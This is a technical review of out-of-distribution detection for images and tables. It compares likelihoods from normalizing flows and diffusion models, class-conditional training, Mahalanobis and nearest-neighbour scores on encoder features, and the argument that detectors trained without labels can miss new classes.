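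Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the class accounts for much of the uncertainty about the pixels in MNIST, while a CIFAR-10 cat can appear in many places and poses. The claim about MNIST can't be literally true, because a label with ten possible values removes at most 3.3 bits of uncertainty about an image, and an MNIST image takes about 1,000 bits to encode. An explanation based on low-level features fits at least as well. Blending two plain digits produces faint grey strokes, which are rare in MNIST. When the digits are on photographic backgrounds, which contain every shade of grey, these strokes no longer reveal the blend.

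### Giving the labels more weight

If labels contribute too little to the likelihood, one remedy is to increase their weight. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) derives a loss for this from information theory. The loss has the same form as JEM's, apart from a small amount of added noise, and weights the label term by β instead of γ.

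Setting β = 1 gives ordinary class-conditional training. Ardizzone and colleagues point out that this pulls each latent vector towards the centre of its own class but doesn't push it away from the other centres. The centres therefore tend to collapse together, and the flow ends up modelling the data as a whole. A larger β also pushes each vector away from the centres of the other classes.

They trained flows of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and scored single images with a typicality test. Three of their OOD datasets keep the CIFAR-10 classes and change only the appearance, by rotating the colours, adding faint noise, or replacing the photographs with coloured line drawings. The fourth, ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, has image statistics similar to those of CIFAR-10 but different content.

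| Training | Classification error | Bits per dimension | Rotated colours | Drawings | Noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label term, β = 0 | – | 4.80 | 70.7% | 85.7% | 91.1% | 55.8% |
| Class-conditional likelihood, β = 1 | 61.8% | 4.81 | 70.7% | 83.3% | 91.0% | 55.8% |
| β = 3,072 | 10.3% | 5.25 | 78.8% | 67.3% | 77.2% | 54.6% |
| Label term only | 8.7% | 17.27 | 57.0% | 90.3% | 50.2% | 54.4% |

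The last four columns are AUROCs. Ordinary class-conditional training gives almost the same AUROCs as training without labels. At β = 3,072 the flow classifies nearly 90% of images correctly, yet its AUROC on ImageNet is a point lower than without labels. ImageNet also contains dogs and trucks, so no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, but 55% is close to guessing. The labels mostly changed the flow's response to appearance, and they made detection worse on drawings and noise.

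The labels did improve the class probabilities. Ardizzone and colleagues used the entropy of these probabilities to measure how much more uncertainty there was about the class on OOD images than on CIFAR-10 test images. On ImageNet, the increase was 0.61 for the flow with β = 3,072, 0.34 for an ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the flow with β = 1. The density leaves out most of this information because p(y | x) can change the class score by only a few bits.

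Even a flow that classifies well may rely on low-level features to do so. When Ardizzone and colleagues generated images from the frog class, they got only textures and concluded that the model recognised frogs by texture alone.

Class information is also limited in newer flows. *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu et al., 2025) tested a class-conditional TARFlow, a transformer-based flow, on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. The test started with an equal blend of all 1,000 class labels and picked the class whose weight, if increased slightly, would raise the image's likelihood most. This identified the correct class for 40.0% of images, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but well below what ordinary classifiers achieve.

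Training the flow's internal features to match those of a pretrained image encoder raised the accuracy to 57.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the blocks nearest the pixels specialise in low-level spatial statistics. In a second flow, which modelled compressed 256 × 256 images, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 40.2% between 400,000 and 1 million training steps, while the generated images improved. Chen and colleagues measured classification and image quality, but not OOD detection. Even if the flow identified every class perfectly, scoring by class would add at most 10 bits to an image's log-likelihood.

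### Other classes as negative examples

Schirrmeister and colleagues obtained a clearer gain by using labels to choose negative examples. Unlike the unlabelled version, their labelled Glow has one Gaussian per class, and its outlier loss also uses images from the other classes as negatives for each class. For example, training lowers the cat-class density of dog images, as well as that of general images from Tiny Images.

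The table gives AUROCs for the contribution of Glow's last scale. Both versions use the outlier loss with Tiny Images.

| ID data | OOD data | Without labels | With labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 96.1% | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 88.3% | +2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.1% | 95.3% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84.5% | 89.6% | +5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 61.9% | 67.0% | +5.1 |
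| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 84.6% | 85.7% | +1.1 |
| Mean | | 84.7% | 87.0% | +2.3 |

The gains of 2.9 and 5.1 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are several times the standard deviation across three training runs (at most 0.7 points). These are the pairs whose images differ mainly in class, so the labels probably made the density more sensitive to content. The ratio to the general Glow improved by similar amounts on the same pairs, from 84.5% to 87.4% and from 59.8% to 64.9%.

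The labels still contributed much less than the general images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the last scale reached 60.0% with neither labels nor the outlier loss. Adding only the outlier loss, which uses the general images, raised this by 25.4 points. The labels might have added more without the outlier loss, which may already have taught the model some of the same distinctions, but Schirrmeister and colleagues report no labelled model trained without it.

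They also do not test the two label-dependent changes separately. The negatives are the more likely cause of the gain, because the β = 1 flow of Ardizzone and colleagues used class Gaussians without negatives and was no better at detection than the unlabelled flow. The comparison is indirect, because the β = 1 flow used a different score and no general images.

A classifier makes better use of similar information. Schirrmeister and colleagues compare their results with those of a classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained to give uncertain predictions on outlier images. This classifier, which did not have to model pixels, reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 75.7% in the other direction, 5.0 and 8.7 points above the labelled Glow.

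### Class-conditional diffusion models

A diffusion model can take the class as an extra input to its denoising network. If the detector uses the resulting likelihoods, the log₂ K bound applies as it does to a flow. The bound doesn't apply if the detector uses reconstruction error, because that error is not a log-density.

*Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) uses reconstruction error to authenticate printed codes. Its denoising network receives a printed code and a text prompt naming the printer, and learns to recover the digital template from which the code was printed. The network trains only on authentic prints and works on compressed versions of the images rather than raw pixels.

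*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested both kinds of score on a classifier's features. Conditioning on the class did not noticeably improve the likelihoods, but it allowed a score based on the denoising loss under different classes, and this score was more robust than the likelihood.

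## Estimating density on learned features instead of pixels

A class label adds only a few bits to an image's likelihood, but it can shape every number in the vector that an encoder computes from the image. Many recent detectors therefore fit the density to these vectors:

1. Take a trained encoder and freeze its weights.
2. Pass the ID training images through it and store the vectors.
3. Fit a density p(z) to the stored vectors.
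4. Compute the vector z of each new image, and reject the image if p(z) falls below a threshold chosen on held-out ID images.

The resulting score is the density of the feature vector, not of the image. An encoder isn't invertible, so a Jacobian determinant can't convert p(z) into p(x), and two images with the same vector get the same score even if their textures differ. Density also depends on the coordinates, which the encoder sets, so we should expect the choice of encoder to matter a great deal, as it did when Elflein and colleagues fitted energy-based models to a classifier's features.

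### One Gaussian per class

The best-known density of this kind has one Gaussian for each class. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. They then score an image by its distance to the nearest class:

M(z) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

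This is the negative square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 among ID images. A difference of 10 in the first feature then adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds 100.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that the classes share one covariance matrix because a single class usually has too few images to estimate its own. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 2,048 features. Their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class.

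Using one covariance matrix for all classes also gives the method the same form as a classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the method to linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian. Expanding the distance gives the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is the same for every class and so cancels when Bayes' rule turns the class densities into class probabilities. The resulting probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of z, which is what a classifier's last layer computes.

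The survey reports that assigning images to the nearest Gaussian classifies them about as well as the softmax does, and cites this as support for the Gaussian assumption. But classification accuracy can't test the term of the Gaussian density that cancels when classes are compared. A detector needs that term because it makes the density fall in every direction away from the data.

The full method also changes each image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, and it combines distances from several layers using weights from a logistic regression. Fitting that regression requires examples the detector should reject as well as ID images. Later studies often use only the last hidden layer, so they don't need the regression or the examples to reject.

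Density estimates on learned features can still rank out-of-distribution images as more typical than in-distribution ones. Bhuyan applied the Mahalanobis method to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROCs of 95.7% against SVHN and 83.0% against CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 88.4% against SVHN, 48.3% against CIFAR-10 and 28.2% against CelebA. Bhuyan attributes the CelebA result to splitting the density into 100 Gaussians. Another possible reason is that CIFAR-100 includes classes such as man and woman, so CelebA's portraits partly resemble the training data.

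### Flows on classifier features

Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a RealNVP flow. They trained it on features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which turned each image into 1,792 numbers. The table shows AUROCs for the same type of flow trained on pixels and on these features.

| ID data | OOD data | Pixels | EfficientNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
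| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0% | 100.0% |

The vectors have more than half as many entries as the images have pixel values (3,072), so Kirichenko and colleagues argue that high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. The encoder had learned from ImageNet's labels, not those of CIFAR-10, CelebA or SVHN, so labels from other data can produce useful features. The only weak result was for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the likelihoods overlapped considerably.

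### Diffusion models on ImageNet features

Ding and colleagues tested a much larger problem, using ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as the ID data. The OOD data were textures, photographs of species from iNaturalist, and two collections of varied images, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. They fitted a diffusion model to the vectors from each encoder and computed likelihoods with the diffusion model's continuous-flow formula. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card because the vectors are much smaller than the images.

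The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four OOD datasets. The last column uses the distance to nearby training vectors instead of a diffusion model.

| Encoder | Trained with labels? | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| DINO | No | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | No | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| ViT | Yes | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| Swin | Yes | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| DeiT | Yes | 82.9% | 85.5% |
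| ResNet-50d | Yes | 83.2% | 89.7% |
| RepVGG | Yes | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| BiT | Yes | 81.7% | 85.2% |

The diffusion density did worse on features from the last three encoders, which are convolutional networks, than on features from the others, which are transformers. Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional features may need a larger density model because they have 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, compared with 768 or 1,024 for the transformers.

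Conditioning the diffusion model on the class that the classifier predicted raised the average for ViT from 95.18% to 96.35%, the best of the ten label-based methods compared. The Mahalanobis method reached 96.02%. For the other five supervised encoders, conditioning added between 0.4 and 1.3 points.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found no such gain with a ResNet-18 encoder trained on the ID dataset. Conditioning changed the AUROC by at most 0.11 points for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and lowered it by 2 to 4 points for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

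A class label can matter more for learned features than for pixels. If ViT's 768-number vectors were Gaussian, their log-likelihoods would have a standard deviation of about 28 bits, so a shift of up to 10 bits, the limit for 1,000 classes, could change how some images rank. But most of the effect of labels must come from the encoder. Ding and colleagues count the unconditional ViT result as label-free, although the encoder was trained on labels.

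### Do the features need labels?

The clearest comparison is between MAE and DINO, which use the same type of transformer and both learned from ImageNet-1K without labels. MAE averages 63.76% and DINO averages 87.18%. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, so its features have to preserve pixel detail. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different crops and altered versions of the same image, which encourages it to discard that detail.

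The density estimated on MAE features was still usually higher for iNaturalist images than for ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 41.4%. So moving from pixels to features works only if the features come from a training objective that makes content matter more than local detail.

DINOv2 averaged 93.16%, six points more than DINO. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, but its training method and patch size also differed from DINO's, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the data.

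Labels don't determine the order either. The supervised DeiT did worse than the self-supervised DINO, which has nearly the same architecture, but the supervised ViT did better than the self-supervised DINOv2. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 21,000 classes, as the training data for all six supervised encoders. But the standard version of DeiT was trained on ImageNet-1K alone. If Ding and colleagues used that version, DeiT and DINO learned from the same images.

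The two encoders also differ in training length and in how their makers altered the images, so this is still not a controlled experiment. But the comparison does show that labels are neither necessary for useful features nor enough to guarantee them.

### Classes that the encoder already knows

The density model is trained only on ID vectors, but the encoder may have been trained on images of the OOD classes. ImageNet-O's images come from parts of the full ImageNet collection outside ImageNet-1K. An encoder trained on ImageNet-21K may therefore have learned from labelled images of the classes that the detector should flag as OOD. This overlap may explain part of the difference between the diffusion density's results on ImageNet-O, which were 91.4% with ViT and 79.8% with DINO.

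The same question applies to Ding and colleagues' medical experiment, which treated images of healthy tissue as ID and images of tumours as OOD. The diffusion density reached 61.3% with DINO, which had learned from ordinary photographs, and 81.5% and 89.4% with two encoders trained on tissue images. All three encoders were trained without labels, but one of the tissue training collections came partly from the Cancer Genome Atlas, which consists largely of tumour samples. A hospital could still use such a detector to find tumours, but we can't infer from this result how well it would find a disease missing from the encoder's training data.

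Encoders trained only on the ID dataset avoid this problem. The next table compares them with other approaches on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including DUO, a detector by Javid and colleagues that uses a pixel diffusion model. The ResNet-18 result comes from *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the DINOv2 results from Bhuyan, and the ResNet-34 result from *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023).

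| Features and score | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, DUO, no labels | 87.6% | 65.7% | 153.3% |
| ResNet-18 trained on ID labels, diffusion density | 86.9% | 73.1% | 160.0% |
| ResNet-34 trained on ID labels, class Gaussians | 89.0% | 73.6% | 162.6% |
| DINOv2, no labels, diffusion density | 96.3% | 92.3% | 188.6% |
| DINOv2, no labels, nearest neighbours | 97.6% | 93.0% | 190.6% |

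Features trained on ID labels do 7 to 8 points better than DUO when CIFAR-100 is the ID data, but barely differ from it when the datasets are swapped. DINOv2, which is trained without labels, does far better in both cases. Its very large training set probably covers most of the everyday objects in both datasets, so its features can separate classes that training on CIFAR alone doesn't require a model to represent.

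### Encoders that respond to different shifts

Bhuyan compared DINOv2 with ResNet-50 and CLIP, an encoder trained on images with their captions, by fitting a separate diffusion density to the features of each. CIFAR-10 was the ID data, and the OOD data included CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Encoder | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
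|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Diffusion density | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| CLIP | Nearest neighbours | 93.0% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion density | 86.8% | 96.4% | 56.9% |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 97.8% | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion density | 76.2% | 77.0% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 97.0% | 77.5% | 93.6% |
| All three | Combined densities | 95.1% | 94.2% | 96.3% |

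The density on CLIP features works best for house numbers, the one on DINOv2 features for new classes, and the one on ResNet-50 features for corruptions. To combine them, Bhuyan converts each log-likelihood to its percentile among held-out in-distribution images and takes the lowest percentile as the score. An image at the 40th percentile for CLIP, the 1st for DINOv2 and the 60th for ResNet-50 scores 1%. The full method, EncMin2L, uses two versions of each encoder's features, one rescaled and one not, and recalibrates the scores after combining each pair.

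Bhuyan proves that, for any fixed threshold, the lowest percentile detects at least as many OOD inputs as any single encoder, but it also raises more false alarms. With three independent encoders, the threshold must drop from 5% to 1.7% to keep false alarms at 5%. An image whose lowest percentile is 3% would then pass, although the encoder that gave it that percentile would have rejected it on its own. This is why the combination trails the best single density by 2 to 3 points on each dataset.

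However, the combination has no very weak result in this table, and each encoder contributes to that. Removing CLIP lowered the AUROC on SVHN by 12 points, removing DINOv2 lowered it on CIFAR-100 by 11, and removing ResNet-50 lowered it on CIFAR-10C by 13. EncMin2L avoided weak results less well with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, reaching only 80.6% against SVHN.

Bhuyan also proposes two measures for choosing encoders without OOD data. The first is how far the average log-likelihood falls when ID images are blurry and noisy. It ranked the six densities in the same order as their AUROCs on CIFAR-10C, though CIFAR-10C also contains blur and noise. The second, the share of the variation in log-likelihood that class membership explains, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the AUROC on CIFAR-100. This measure is harder to interpret, because a density with ten well-separated classes would score zero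 if the classes had equal average log-likelihoods.

EncMin2L uses no CIFAR labels, but CLIP was trained on captions and the usual ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels, so the combination still relies on human descriptions of images.

### Density or nearest-neighbour distance?

Nearest-neighbour detectors store the training vectors and score an image by its distance r to the k-th closest one. This is also a rough estimate of density. If a ball of radius r around z contains k of N training vectors, then

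p(z) ≈ k / (N · V · rᵈ)

where d is the number of features and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking images by r is therefore the same as ranking them by this estimate. The question is whether a learned density improves on it.

Nearest neighbours usually detect OOD data better than a density estimated on learned features. They did better than the diffusion density for seven of Ding and colleagues' nine encoders, and in seven of the nine comparisons in Bhuyan's table. In the ResNet-18 study, they did better in every group of tests, by 1 to 4 points for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but by about 29 points for ImageNet-200, where the likelihood reached only 52.2% on near OOD data and 63.8% on far OOD data. The diffusion model may have been too small for 200 classes, according to the study. The clearest exception is ViT, where Ding and colleagues' density was 2.7 points better.

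Some of these failures come from the density rather than the features. With DINOv2 on corrupted images, nearest neighbours reached 86.7%, so the encoder's vectors contain much of the information needed, but the diffusion density reached only 56.9%. Bhuyan instead attributes the low score to features that change little under corruption. Nearest neighbours also did better on SVHN with ResNet-50 features, reaching 97.0%, while the diffusion density reached only 76.2%, about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues' flow with EfficientNet features.

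Nearest-neighbour scores can also suffer from the likelihood paradox. If ID vectors came from N(0, I) in 768 dimensions, a new ID vector would typically lie about 39 from a training vector. The origin would lie only about 28 from one, so it would usually score as more familiar than real ID inputs. Nearest neighbours may do better than the diffusion model in practice because the neighbour distance always grows when a vector moves far enough from every stored one, whereas the diffusion model has to extrapolate to vectors unlike any in its training.

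The learned density is more practical because it doesn't require storing the training vectors or choosing k. Ding and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 before settling on 50.

Lafon and colleagues improved a simple density without replacing it. They compared class Gaussians with an energy-based model on the features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the Gaussians scored 81.3% and the energy-based model 79.5%. The energy-based model was slightly better on near OOD data but scored 91.0% on SVHN, compared with 96.4% for the Gaussians. It was also much more sensitive to the amount of data, and its average fell by 12 points with a tenth of the training images, compared with 0.3 for the Gaussians.

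Their method, HEAT, keeps the Gaussians and learns a correction:

E(z) = E_Gaussian(z) + E_correction(z)

HEAT trains the correction with contrastive divergence and penalizes its squared size to keep the total energy close to the Gaussian energy. The average rose to 82.1%. HEAT retained the Gaussians' strong results on SVHN because the Gaussian energy still rises far from the training data, where the correction has little data to learn from. Nearest neighbours reached 81.4% on the same features, so learning a density can help, though here by less than one point.

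### When a better fit detects worse

Li and colleagues gave a more fundamental reason for doubt. They took the class Gaussians that the Mahalanobis method fits to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every feature as equally variable and uncorrelated with the others. This made the Gaussians fit the features worse but improved detection.

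This can improve detection. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 uncorrelated features, where the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have standard deviations of 0.1. An OOD input differs from ID inputs only in the first feature, by five standard deviations.

- With the correct covariance, every feature adds 1 to the squared distance of an ID input on average. The total is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. The OOD input's total is only 25 higher, so the AUROC is about 65%.
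- With the identity matrix, the variable feature dominates the distance, and the AUROC is over 99.9%.

If the OOD input differed by five standard deviations in one of the other features instead, the correct covariance would still give 65%, but the identity matrix would give about 50%. The best weighting depends on what the OOD inputs look like, which we can't learn from ID data.

Li and colleagues confirmed this with real features. They used ID and OOD images to select the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

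Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, varying the depth, learning rate and training length, and found that models with a better fit detected OOD data better. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' opposite conclusion about fit. Many of Ding and colleagues' weaker models had probably just not learned the ID distribution well, while Li and colleagues started from a fitted model and changed which directions it emphasised.

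The ResNet-18 study also tested simpler densities. On near OOD data for CIFAR-10, a single Gaussian that ignored correlations reached 69.2%, against 87.3% for the diffusion model. Relative Mahalanobis distance, another Gaussian method, did better than both, reaching 89.8% on the same features. It subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all classes together. This makes it a likelihood ratio, so it can cancel variation that all the classes share.

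Larger encoders reduce these problems slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features to estimate how well any detector could do on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes. Even with features from the largest DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was below 95%, and ordinary detectors did considerably worse. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might separate the features better.

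### Tables of measurements

Tabular data offer a further test, because their columns often already describe meaningful properties. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal rows in each of 47 tabular datasets, then scored the other half together with the anomalies.

The likelihood had an average AUROC of 85.8%, the highest of 14 methods. Its AUROC fell below 50% on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 46.5%. Eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 50% on yeast, so the cause was probably the dataset rather than the flow. The averages are somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets.

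They argue that reversed rankings are rare partly because the data have few columns, usually under 100. They prove that if the features are independent and the OOD data have sufficiently low entropy, the likelihood advantage of the OOD data can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this on images, they reduced each image to a limited number of independent components and trained RealNVP on those.

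| ID data | OOD data | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 8.4% | 20.4% | 34.9% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 12.1% | 27.5% | 47.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.3% | 91.4% | 86.2% |

Using fewer components weakens the reversal but doesn't remove it, even with only 30 components. In the earlier example of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, the AUROC is still only 20% in two dimensions. Low dimension therefore can't be the main reason tabular likelihoods work.

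Their other explanation is that a table's columns predict each other less well than pixels do. They estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension and divided it by the number of columns, or of pixel values for images. The ratio was 0.4% for CIFAR-10, 42% for a table of satellite measurements and 81% for a table of waveforms. Such tables lack the smoothness that dominates image likelihoods.

This explanation fits what coupling layers learn from images, but the ratio doesn't reliably predict detection performance. Kim and colleagues report that among the 28 datasets where the flow wasn't in the top two, 82% had a ratio below one half. They don't give the share for the other 19, so we can't tell whether low ratios go with worse detection. Image features are a clearer counterexample. For 512-dimensional feature vectors, the ratio was only 4.5% for CIFAR-10 and 3.5% for SVHN, much closer to the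 ratios for pixels than to those for most tables. Yet the flow had a higher AUROC than all six other deep methods on nine of ten sets of image and text features.

The type of anomaly may matter too. Unlike images of house numbers, anomalies in a table are often scattered over unusual values, which gives them high entropy. By the entropy identity, scattered anomalies should get low likelihoods on average, even from a model that captures nothing about what the columns mean.

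## What detectors trained without labels miss

DINOv2 learned without labels, yet its features separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than features trained on the CIFAR labels do. But Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a detector does need labels, because a network trained without them may discard the features that set a new class apart.

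### Sufficient and minimal representations

The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, and H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains once x is known. If x and y are independent, I(x; y) is zero.

Suppose a set of photographs shows 8 people with 4 expressions each. All 32 combinations are equally common, and nothing else varies. Identity carries 3 bits of information, expression carries 2, and the photograph x carries 5. An encoder turns x into a representation z for a task y, which here is recognising the person.

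A representation z is sufficient for the task if it keeps all the information x contains about y, so that I(x; y | z) = 0. The whole photograph is sufficient, but it also keeps the expression, which the task doesn't need. A sufficient representation is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient representation, so it keeps as little information about x as a sufficient representation can.

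The information bottleneck loss rewards both properties:

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

The first term charges for every bit that z keeps, and the second gives credit for bits about the task. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) traces this loss to work published in 2000. With β = 2, the example gives these values:

| What z keeps | I(x; z) | I(z; identity) | Sufficient? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
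| Identity and expression | 5 | 3 | Yes | −1 |
| Identity only | 3 | 3 | Yes | −3 |
| Expression only | 2 | 0 | No | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

Keeping the expression costs 2 bits and earns no credit, so the best representation drops it.

### The label blindness theorem

Training without labels replaces y with a surrogate task made from the images themselves, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated. Yang and colleagues assume that an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the surrogate task depends only on x₁. They prove that any sufficient representation with the lowest bottleneck loss satisfies I(x₂; z) = 0. In outline:

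1. The encoder computes z from x, so I(x; z) equals H(z).
2. All sufficient representations carry the same information about the task. Their losses therefore differ only in H(z), and the best one has the smallest H(z).
3. The smallest sufficient z contains the answer to the task and nothing more.
4. That answer depends only on x₁, which is independent of x₂, so z contains nothing about x₂.

A second result covers the choice of training data. Suppose the ID photographs show happy, sad and neutral faces, and angry faces are OOD. Identity and expression are independent, so leaving out the angry faces doesn't change the mix of people. The encoder still learns only identity, and angry faces produce the same vectors as the others, so every score computed from those vectors has an AUROC of 50%. Yang and colleagues call this strict label blindness.

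Real features are seldom exactly independent. For example, two altered copies of one photograph share an expression as well as an identity. Yang and colleagues therefore use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate when z carries only a little information about the label. If ID and OOD images are equally common, z must carry 1 bit of information about the label to separate them perfectly. If it carries only 0.1 bits, any detector based on z misclassifies at least 32% of images.

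The theorem shows that for any compressed representation, someone could choose labels that the representation misses. It doesn't imply that unlabelled training fails on most labels people care about. DINOv2's success on CIFAR is consistent with this, since the features that identify a truck also help to match two crops of the same photograph.

### Holding out classes from one dataset

Most benchmarks take the ID and OOD images from different datasets, which may also differ in background, framing or style. Yang and colleagues remove these differences by splitting a single dataset. Their adjacent OOD benchmark picks 25% of the classes at random as OOD, trains on the other 75%, and repeats this with three different splits. They used three datasets:

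- ICML Facial Expressions, with 7 expressions and about 36,000 faces
- Stanford Cars, with 196 models and 16,185 photographs
- Food-101, with 101 dishes and 101,000 photographs

The supervised detector was a ResNet-50 classifier scored by its highest class probability. One unlabelled encoder used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image and different vectors to different images. Another learned to predict image rotations. The diffusion detector was the checkerboard-mask one that had separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly by filling in masked images. CLIPN, a detector built on CLIP, was trained on captioned images but not on these datasets. The table gives AUROCs.

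| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, highest class probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Diffusion, squared error | 55.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 58.7% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

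On each dataset, the supervised detector beat the best detector trained only on unlabelled images by 14 to 16 points. Most results from the detectors trained without labels are close to random guessing.

Labels improved the ranking, but the supervised detector was also too poor to be usable. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of images from new classes that it also accepted (its FPR95) was 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food. Guessing gives 95%.

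CLIPN did better than the supervised detector on cars and food. Yang and colleagues explain that CLIPN's training captions often named car models and dishes, so it had in effect seen labels. Captions with the word "angry" often came with pictures without a face, such as a picture of a fist, which would explain CLIPN's weak result on facial expressions.

The unlabelled methods did much better when the images differed more. With SimCLR and nearest neighbours, a detector trained on faces, cars or food rejected CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with AUROCs of 98.1% to 99.8%. Held-out classes within CIFAR-10 were harder, but SimCLR reached 77.6%, against 85.3% for the supervised detector. The standard deviations across the splits were 6 to 8 points, so this difference is uncertain. Within CIFAR-100, SimCLR reached 70.2% and the supervised detector 78.3%, and the splits varied by only about a point.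 Yang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR learns more relevant features on CIFAR and that CIFAR's classes look less alike.

Even a strong pretrained encoder can miss new classes in a specialised field. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour detector on pretrained features of medical, satellite and agricultural images. Its FPR95 was 0.9% for images from outside the field, but 79.7% for unseen classes within it.

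How much this matters depends on which inputs a system will receive. A dataset of diseases collected today can't include future ones, and a scan of a new disease may look very similar to the training scans. But Yang and colleagues accept that detection trained without labels is adequate if users expect only out-of-distribution inputs that look different from the training data. It is also adequate if the system only has to detect whether any disease is present, because mistaking a new disease for a known one does no harm in that case.

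### Lost or underweighted?

The theorem predicts failure because the representation has lost the relevant information. Yang and colleagues allow an exception where "compression is not possible", which covers normalizing flows because they are invertible. In the example of the 32 photographs, a flow would keep all 5 bits, including the 2 about expression.

Normalizing flows miss new classes, as Glow did when CIFAR-100 was the OOD data. The latent vector contained information about the class, but this information affected the likelihood very little compared with smoothness and texture.

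No score computed from an encoder's output can recover a feature the encoder has lost, but if the score merely underweights a feature, another score may recover it without retraining. For example, using only the contribution of Glow's last scale made CIFAR-100 somewhat easier to detect. Someone still has to decide which features deserve more weight, and because ID images alone don't settle that, the decision needs another source of guidance, such as labels.

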